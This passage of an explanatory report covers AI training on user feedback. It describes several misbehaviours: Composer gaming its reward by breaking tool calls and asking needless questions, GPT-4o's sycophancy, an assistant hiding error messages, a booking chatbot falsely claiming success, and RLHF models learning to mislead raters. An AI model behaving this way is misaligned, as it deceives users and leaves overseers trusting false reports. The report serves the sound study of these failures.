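| Breaks the call on hard tasks, examples discarded | 45 | 50 | 0.65 |
| Breaks the call on hard tasks, each scored −0.25 | 45 | 100 | 0.20 |

With the discarding rule, the average reward more than doubles even though users get less done. The success rate in the remaining data rises from 50% to 90%. Statisticians call the discarded data "missing not at random", because whether an example is missing depends on what it would have shown. Collecting more data under the same rule would not help, since the software would keep deleting the same kind of failure.

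Cursor's engineers fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. In the calculation, a broken call then receives a penalty of 0.25, so an honest attempt has a higher expected reward if it has any chance of success.

### Questions that postponed an edit

Composer also learned a less obvious way to avoid penalties, which was to respond to risky requests with clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues say that, because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to avoid editing never reversed. Without intervention, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. They noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, but they have not published the new formula.

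This was harder to fix than the broken tool calls because a clarifying question is often the right response. Suppose an ambiguous request gives Composer a 20% chance of writing an acceptable edit. With the same simplified rewards, editing immediately has an expected reward of −0.05, while asking a question earns 0. If the answer would raise the chance to 60%, asking is clearly right. But the model would also earn 0 for a question whose answer it didn't need, and a fixed penalty for questions would discourage useful questions as well as unnecessary ones.

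One possible solution is to score the whole exchange. The useful question would then lead to an edit worth 0.35, the unnecessary one to an edit worth −0.05, and an exchange that ended without the requested edit could count as a rejection. However, the software would have to detect whether the user wanted an edit and when the conversation is over.

A chatbot trained on Meta's thumbs-up data would have learned to ask too few questions, while Cursor's reward led Composer to ask too many. In both cases, the benefit of a question appears only in a later response, and the software did not link that response to the question.

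### Errors by users and errors in the records

Imagining that every user reacts with perfect accuracy is one way to separate the causes. On eBay, star ratings that reflected only the translation would have been useful for training, so clearer instructions or more careful raters might have helped. Perfect users would have made no difference to Composer's broken tool calls, because the software discarded those examples before they could count toward training. The programmers had done nothing wrong, and Cursor could fix the problem without asking them for anything.

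Meta's biases lie between these two. A user who gives a thumbs-up at the end of a pleasant conversation may be judging the conversation accurately. The error arises when the software treats the rating as a judgment of the final reply, much as Cobot credited every hug to its last unprompted action. Meta could ask users to rate each reply separately, but few would probably do it, and those who did might differ from other users.

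A company can also record users' reactions correctly but optimise for the wrong measure. GitHub originally optimised Copilot, its programming assistant, for the share of suggestions that programmers accepted. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. For example, if programmers accepted 90% of two-character suggestions and 40% of 40-character ones, the short suggestions would have the higher acceptance rate but add an average of 1.8 characters per suggestion shown, compared with 16 for the long ones.

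GitHub therefore also began to count how many accepted characters remained in the code. This also helps detect suggestions that a programmer accepts and soon deletes. But unnecessary text can increase a measure based on length. GitHub reports that an early version trained by reinforcement learning produced overlong suggestions with too many comments, so its engineers added penalties for unnecessary commentary. GitHub does not say that the character count caused the overlong suggestions, and the rewards it lists for that training concern quality, relevance and helpfulness.

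### Gains from training on users' behaviour

Behaviour logs can still be useful. After its training, Cursor's Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of opportunities to make suggestions stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) while seeing fewer that they did not want.

Cursor also used A/B tests to measure changes to Composer 1.5. The new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. These figures are better evidence of improvement than a rising training score because Cursor tested the versions on users.

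These figures leave some doubt about what caused the improvement. Faster responses alone may have made users happier. Cursor also gives no sample sizes or margins of error. If Cursor calculates the first figure as a share of the edits Composer made, a model that avoided difficult edits would do better on it, just as a model that broke its tool calls did better on the training data. The share of requests that lead to an edit therefore matters too, and Cursor monitors it.

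Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to exploit its reward. On a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score, while a programmer with work to finish will notice that something is wrong. They describe each attempt to exploit the reward as a kind of "bug report" for the training system. An attempt can serve that purpose only if the user's complaint reaches someone. The discarding rule removed the evidence of failure from the training data, and Cursor's engineers caught the drop in edits by watching a separate measure.

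### Improvements that language-model judges miss

Written feedback can contain more information than a click because users often explain what went wrong, but Liu and colleagues found it hard to benefit from. They had a model rewrite answers with and without the user's feedback, and a reward model scored the versions written without it higher. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) obtained a similar result in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, but argue that the evaluation is at fault.

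To get answers they knew were wrong, they had a language model take strong answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and write four faulty versions of each, each with a different kind of error. For example, it might delete the condition from a database command meant to remove inactive accounts, so that the command would remove every account. The model also wrote a short comment explaining the correction, like one a user might send. The same model and a smaller one then tried to improve the faulty answers, with and without the comment.

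The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 86.3% of the errors by itself and 95.6% with the comment. The smaller Qwen3-8B went from 49.2% to 80.8%. A comment that identified the problem without giving the solution helped less, adding about 6 percentage points for the larger model and 17 for the smaller one. Saying only that the answer was wrong added about 3 and 10 points.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. They first removed comments that reflected only one user's wishes, such as a request for a vegan recipe after the model had given a pasta recipe, because the model should not apply these to everyone. This left 47.9% of the comments. When given this feedback, the larger model resolved the issue in 89% of cases, compared with 70% without it. The smaller model resolved it in 53% of cases, compared with 26% without it.

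The researchers then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge which version of each answer was better. For the real conversations, it chose the larger model's version written without feedback 55.4% of the time and the one written with feedback 32.5% of the time; the rest were ties. In many of these cases, both versions may have fixed the problem, and the one without feedback could then have been better for other reasons. But when only the version with feedback fixed the problem, Gemini chose it only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

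Versions written without feedback contained more changes of style, such as better formatting, and fewer corrections of content than those written with it. The judge seems to have favoured the changes of style, and it may also have lacked the knowledge to recognise the corrections. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's answers, it recognised the corrected version 87.7% of the time if it had been able to fix the same error unaided, and 72.2% of the time if it had needed the comment. Don-Yehiya and colleagues infer that users supply information the models don't have. A judge that lacks the same information would then undervalue the feedback that adds the most.

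The results from real conversations are less reliable than those from the invented errors. Another language model decided whether an issue had been resolved by checking whether the new answer did what the user had asked. This gives an advantage to a version written with the user's comment, even if the comment was mistaken. The check also agreed only weakly with human reviewers on real conversations, with a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the invented errors. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may have been mistakes by the check. In the experiment with invented errors, when only the version with feedback had fixed the error, the judge preferred that version in 54.6% of cases for the larger model and about 81% for the smaller one. This is still a real weakness, but a milder one than it appears from the 34% figure.

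The models in these experiments used each comment to revise a single answer and were not trained on it. The researchers expect the benefit to carry over to training, but a training system would also have to filter personal wishes and false corrections out of a much larger collection. A developer who tries this and uses a language model to compare the old and new versions could reject a real improvement because the language model rates the more polished answer higher.

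## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a worse version of ChatGPT because the users who tried it first had liked it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The company withdrew the update within days and explained the failure in two reports, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

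### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they saw that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

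The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI said this could harm people's mental health and lead them to rely on the chatbot emotionally. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work. Neither report gives a figure for how often the new model flattered people or how much worse it was than the old one.

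### The changes in the update

For each update, OpenAI's engineers test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, more recent data and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

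OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The weight of each reward affects what the model learns. OpenAI believes the April changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. A thumbs-down is still useful because it usually means something went wrong.

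OpenAI called this an early assessment. It said that each change had looked beneficial on its own but "may have played a part" when combined with the others. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. In its shorter report, OpenAI said more simply that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI has not described a test of the same update trained without the thumbs reward, so it is an inference that the reward contributed.

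### How a second reward can weaken the first

Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid answer explains the risks, and a flattering one praises the user's courage. The primary reward gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.7. The thumbs reward, based on how likely the user is to click thumbs-up, gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the primary reward has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are

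Candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

Flattering: 0.7(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.7 + 0.2w

The totals are equal when w is 0.2. The last column of the table shows the factor by which training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer relative to the candid one. It uses the formula for ideal training from the example of distressed raters, with the penalty λ again at 0.1.

| Weight of thumbs reward | Candid total | Flattering total | Odds of flattery multiplied by |
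|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.770 | 0.720 | 0.61 |
| 18% | 0.746 | 0.736 | 0.90 |
| 22% | 0.734 | 0.744 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 0.710 | 0.760 | 1.65 |

Raising the thumbs reward's weight from 18% to 22% reverses the preferred answer, although both primary scores stay the same. The reward also weakens training against flattery before the preference reverses. Training cuts the odds of flattery by almost two thirds without the thumbs reward, but by only a tenth when the reward has a weight of 18%.

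Changes that pass separate tests can also do harm together. Suppose the thumbs reward has a weight of 15%, and a second change raises the flattering answer's primary score from 0.70 to 0.74. The candid answer has the higher total with either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.764 to 0.755 with both. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its scores or weights, but they show how OpenAI's explanation could be right even though every change had looked good separately.

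### Why each review missed the problem

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions before any user sees it. They covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and overall usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases specifically tracked sycophancy. It was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the release process.

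The OpenAI safety evaluations that could block a release mostly tested whether a malicious user could get the model to do direct harm. OpenAI also checked the model's answers about suicide, health and other high-stakes subjects. It measured hallucination and deception mainly to track progress over time. A model that encourages an ordinary user's bad decision could pass most of these tests.

Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the testers did not explicitly flag it, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

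Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The company had to choose between these favourable numbers and a few testers' impressions. It launched the model because of the users' reactions, and later described this as "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about the second report, Willison (2025) argues that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the metrics over the testers.

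### Why the A/B test could not expose the fault

OpenAI's A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. OpenAI had therefore trained the model on one of the measures it later used to judge the model.

In the restaurant example, suppose the old model flatters the user in 30% of such conversations and the new one in 60%. The share of answers with a thumbs-up rises from 62% to 74%, while the average primary score falls from 0.77 to 0.74. The A/B test would correctly find that the new model caused more approval, but it would not show that the approval came from worse answers. The other two measures could have differed from the thumbs-up ratings, but a user who enjoys agreement may also choose it in a comparison and return more often. OpenAI acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough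 detail.

Users still helped reveal the problem within two days of the full release. OpenAI doesn't explain why their feedback was more informative then. Two likely reasons are that far more people were using the model and that they could complain about the flattery in words.

### Experiments on people's preference for agreement

OpenAI's explanation depends on people rewarding agreeable answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) partly supports this. The researchers analysed 15,000 choices that raters had made between pairs of chatbot answers in HH-RLHF, a public dataset released by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how each feature affected the choice. No single feature changed the probability that raters would prefer an answer by more than about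 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

For each of 266 misconceptions, the researchers then showed crowdworkers two answers to a user who believed it. One answer agreed convincingly, and the other corrected the user and explained why. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They may not have held the misconception themselves and could not look anything up, so the result mainly concerns how well raters can spot a persuasive falsehood.

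Sharma and colleagues also examined the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2, which was trained on both human and AI judgments. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer above the explained correction 45% of the time. Two forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning with this reward model, but using it to select the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers reduced two forms. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human approval was probably not the only cause.

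Later experiments put participants in the position of the person seeking advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the other two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a single reply.

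Across the experiments, participants rated the endorsing replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the endorsing chatbot more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. Those who discussed their own conflict with it were 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who received disapproving replies. People could therefore give high ratings to advice that made their conflicts harder to settle.

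Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so their participants may have disliked disapproval more than they liked agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

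### Limits on the preference for agreement

More flattery does not always increase users' approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, an ordinary one with no special instructions, one mildly sycophantic and one strongly sycophantic. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions with one version. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.76 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the ordinary one, but the sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one on satisfaction, trust or respect.

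The ordinary model was already quite agreeable, which may explain why extra flattery added nothing. The accuracy-first version may also have seemed colder. Naveed and Fain did not vary tone and agreement separately, so they could not tell which one lowered its ratings. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly, but a language model graded them, and the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

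Flattery can reduce trust when it is obvious. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) reports an experiment with 224 people that varied separately whether a chatbot paid compliments and whether it shifted its position towards the user's. Shifting position reduced trust in a complimentary chatbot but increased trust in a neutral one. In a study of 100 people, *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) found that participants given a model that agreed with factual errors relied on it only 58% of the time, and that their trust in it fell during the task. People may punish sycophancy only when they notice it and otherwise reward it, which would make their ratings least reliable when the agreement is subtle.

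*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger analysis, found only a weak preference for agreement in the data used for training. It examined three public datasets of human choices, including HH-RLHF. An automatic grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The answers agreed with the user equally in most pairs from two of the datasets and in many from the third.

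| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When the answers differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had made a valid factual claim, but there were exceptions. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers. It trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. The preference for agreement therefore depends on the raters and their instructions as well as on the answers.

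These results weaken the claim that raters generally want flattery, but they do not rule out the thumbs data as a cause of ChatGPT's flattery. None of the three datasets contains clicks from ChatGPT users, and training can magnify a small preference, as in the example of the distressed raters.

Sycophancy may also come from sources other than human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with scores from an AI judge. They deliberately chose values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that were likely to make the judge favour sycophancy. Models whose judges emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models whose judges de-emphasised them. OpenAI's other rewards could have contributed in a similar way, though the company has not reported that they did.

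### What OpenAI promised to change

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including those of personality, deception and hallucination, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgments even when A/B results looked good, a decision it had got wrong in April. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline and A/B tests, sometimes offer new models to volunteers before launch, and announce even small updates with their known limitations.

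The shorter OpenAI report contains two further remedies that later research calls into question. One was to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. People felt increasingly understood by the affirming chatbot and consistently rated its conversations as more helpful than the neutral one's. Yet they reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. Asking users to rate the chatbot later would not have revealed this effect, because the question would have had to be about their lives outside the chat.

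The other remedy was to let users adjust ChatGPT's behaviour and choose between personalities. Many might choose the more sycophantic option, as the participants in the three-chatbot experiment did. Personal information can also make a model more sycophantic without the user choosing this. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. This makes OpenAI's suspicion about memory more plausible, but the controlled tests used a short profile rather than ChatGPT's memory, so they cannot show what memory did in April 2025.

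### Sycophancy in later models

OpenAI reported a large improvement with GPT-5, released in August 2025. During training, the company scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document on the model's safety tests, the sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests, a random sample of the main model's answers contained 69% less sycophancy for free users and 75% less for paying users.

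The A/B result is more useful than the approval figures from April because it measured sycophancy directly in real conversations. However, OpenAI had trained the model to do well on a sycophancy score, and does not say in the card whether the evaluation used the same scoring method. If it did, the model could have learned to avoid what that method detected while remaining sycophantic in other ways.

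Independent tests suggest that this kind of gap exists. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) note in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a test of whether models validate people seeking advice, avoid direct criticism and accept their version of events. Different tests can also give opposite rankings. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether a model gives in when a user disputes a fact, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. When Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy was a significant problem, but the experts disagreed considerably about which behaviours counted.

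Naveed and Fain published more detailed figures for GPT-5.4-mini in November 2026. Without special instructions, the model agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of two-option questions, where a model unaffected by that view would average about 50%. When given opposite accounts of the same conflict, it told both sides that they were not in the wrong in 24.6% of 1,591 cases. It answered 59.6% of factual questions correctly after a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Instructions to put accuracy first raised this to 81.9%, which means that much of the behaviour could be changed without retraining. The tests used a small model with no special system prompt, and ChatGPT's main models may behave differently.

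OpenAI's published measurements of sycophancy have become harder to track. The safety section of the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (OpenAI, April 2026) has no heading for sycophancy, and neither does any part of the card for ChatGPT's new default models, *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, August 2026). The August card instead reports emotional reliance, one of the concerns raised by the GPT-4o update. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations, 96.1% of answers from the larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for the previous default. OpenAI considered the two largely comparable and saw no increase in bad responses in tests with real users. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, but the emotional reliance scores cannot be compared with the sycophancy score of 0.052 it reported for GPT-5.

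Other companies' models are also sycophantic on some subjects. In a May 2026 study of people asking its chatbot Claude for personal guidance, quoted by Willison, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. It described these two subjects as exceptions. A low average across all conversations can hide a high rate in those where people ask for advice about their lives.

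## Approval given to failed work

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about joint work with the AI company DeepMind, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects. Instead, it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object. On video it looked as if it was holding the object, and the people judging the videos rewarded it.

The raters compared pairs of clips, a method that also taught another simulated robot to do backflips. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, each clip lasted one to two seconds, and hired raters took an average of three to five seconds to choose. From a single camera, a hand hovering in front of an object can look the same as a hand closed around it. Raters could say they were unable to compare two clips, but someone who thinks they have seen a grasp has no reason to do so. More raters would not have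 corrected this error, because it was systematic.

OpenAI addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easy to judge. The post gives no figures for how often the robot had fooled people or how well the lines worked. DeepMind (2020) later used the case as an example of how errors in human feedback can make a reward model inaccurate.

People also approve of work they can see has failed, out of politeness. A shopper who leaves with nothing may still thank the assistant for trying. A system that treats thanks as approval then records the failure as a success, as happened with the robot hand.

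### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF learns when raters see only part of what happened. They assume that a rater forms a belief about the rest and judges the value they expect. If s is what really happened and o(s) is what the rater saw, the system learns

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′)

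where the sum covers every possible course of events s′, B is the probability the rater gives it, and G is its true value. Even with unlimited comparisons, training maximises G_obs, the value as it appears to the rater, and not G.

One of the paper's examples is an AI assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. In this example, a failed installation is worth −5 to the user and an untouched computer is worth 0. A user who sees an error message scores the attempt −5. A user who sees no message thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant changed nothing and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, so they score the attempt at its expected value, −1. Suppressing the message therefore raises the score of a failed installation by four points, even though the computer is just as broken. If the user assumed that a missing message always meant a hidden failure, suppressing it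 would not raise the score.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which the system sacrifices actual performance to make a good impression. They prove that if training on such feedback produces behaviour worse than the best available, that behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. Developers who know what the rater believes can sometimes correct for it and recover the true values, but in other cases no amount of feedback is enough.

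*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports a similar effect in a language model. In one test environment, a chatbot tried to make bookings with a tool that returned errors the user could not see. Training on user feedback led the chatbot to claim that the bookings had succeeded, or to steer the user away from booking.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

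Raters can also have the evidence but too little time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers knew the correct answers to the reading questions from people who had worked without a time limit. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for its problem, an average of 34.

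Researchers trained the reading model in two ways, one using a reward model built from human judgments of similar arguments and the other using a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage available. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgments.

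| Training | Change in approval | Share of judgments that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. After the task-specific training, raters would have done better by tossing a coin.

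The trained reading model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and defended wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so raters relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One of these programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's attempt at the same problem.

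Raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540), so carelessness does not explain the result. Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

### The missing passages

Wen's team presented the effect as a result of ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disagreed. The reward models had scored arguments about a story without seeing the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being right.

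The model in training saw only the opening of each story. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and it judged that 86% to 89% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to determine the answer. A model without that information can raise its score only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

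Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the full stories, a newer model, and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original model did not learn to answer correctly. It does not fully explain why the model got worse, because the decline disappeared even with the shortened stories. Chandna and colleagues nevertheless say that the missing text explains the decline.

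The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, because the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect in that experiment.

In a reply published with the critique, Wen's team said that the flawed rewards were part of the design, because people with little time cannot check a long article either and many developers shorten texts during training. But a hurried rater who has the passage can still catch some errors, while a reward model without it can catch none. The finding that real people accepted more wrong answers still stands. It shows what can happen when training rewards persuasion and the model cannot find the truth, but it is much weaker evidence of how often normal training has this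 effect.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found higher ratings alongside more misleading language. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, its answers contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). These measures of the model's language do not count how many wrong answers people believed.

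### A model that learned from its users every night

Polite users cause a different problem, because they approve work they know has failed. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) examined what happens when a model keeps learning from such users and nobody checks the results. Most of its 127 simulated runs covered 14 days, and some covered a year. The models were small enough to run on a phone, with 0.6 billion parameters in most runs.

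Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. Overnight, the system trained the model on those attempts and some from recent days, and the updated model started work the next morning.

Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model had to find and buy a product that matched a request. An attempt counted as a failure if it scored below 0.5 out of 1. Regular exams on 50 separate tasks measured progress on a scale from 0 to 100.

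When attempts were judged by their true outcomes, the exam score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own attempts averaged 55 on day 7 but only 27 on day 14. In five year-long runs where the model judged itself but could also read the user's reaction, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and fell to 5 by the end of the year, compared with 61 for a run that used true outcomes.

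These scores mostly measure one simple skill, completing a purchase. The model completed a purchase in 19% of exam tasks at the start and in 99% after two weeks of learning from true outcomes, but the products it bought matched the requests no better than before. When a run collapsed, the model had largely stopped buying anything. The results may not carry over to subtler skills.

### Polite shoppers

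Kongsilp also tried a separate model as the judge. The judge was given the user's request, next move and words, but not what the shopping model had done. It stayed fixed during a run, so training the shopping model could not affect the judge's standards.

In one experiment, the simulated users reacted to failures in more human ways. Some complained, some moved on without comment, and some gave up politely. After the model bought nothing in one attempt, the user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left. The reader gave this reaction the top score of 100 with 92% confidence, and the system trained on the failed attempt.

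Three of the five runs with this reader fell to scores between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. That night, each of the three had learned from between one and three polite give-ups. The other two runs reached 55 and 57 by day 14, close to the 62 achieved with true outcomes.

In a later test on recorded reactions, the reader misclassified 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes and recognised 70% of plain acceptances. Even a modest error rate is dangerous when most attempts fail. Suppose the system learns only from these reactions, half of all failures end politely, and a third of successes end with a plain acceptance.

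| Successful attempts out of 30 | Failures taken as lessons | Successes taken as lessons | Share of lessons that are failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 24 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 8% |

An evaluator who approves failed work gives mostly misleading feedback to a weak model and mostly accurate feedback to a skilled one. Training on the misleading feedback makes the weak model fail more often, so even less of the feedback it later receives is accurate.

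The first night was decisive in the real data too. Of the 20 WebShop runs that used some version of the reader, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those ended with scores between 0 and 3. Only one of the other thirteen ended below 28, and it had never accepted a lesson. Since every run began at about the same level, this comparison is fairly good evidence that early bad lessons lowered the scores.

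Kongsilp also compared 97 WebShop runs that used different judges. Runs with a larger share of failures among their lessons generally scored lower on the day 14 exam, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.81. Without the runs that used true outcomes, the correlation was −0.61.

The correlation is partly circular, as the paper acknowledges. A collapsed model produces only failures, so any further lessons must be failures too. All the judges except the true-outcome judge also let the model retry some failed attempts and learn from the comparison, which could have affected the scores. Among runs where the model judged itself, the share of failures only weakly separated good results from bad ones.

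### Asking first whether there was a verdict

The reader that caused the collapses assessed only how satisfied the user was. Kongsilp built a new version that first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, silence, thanks for trying, and remarks such as "I guess that'll do" do not count, so the system learns nothing from them. If the verdict is clear, the reader scores it. The attempt can become a lesson only if the reader is at least 80% confident that the verdict is clear and at least 70% confident in the score.

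On 2,622 reactions recorded in the earlier runs, the new reader misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the older reader. But it recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70%. The test was not fully independent, because the instructions for labelling its training data included an example almost identical to the give-up that the older reader had misclassified.

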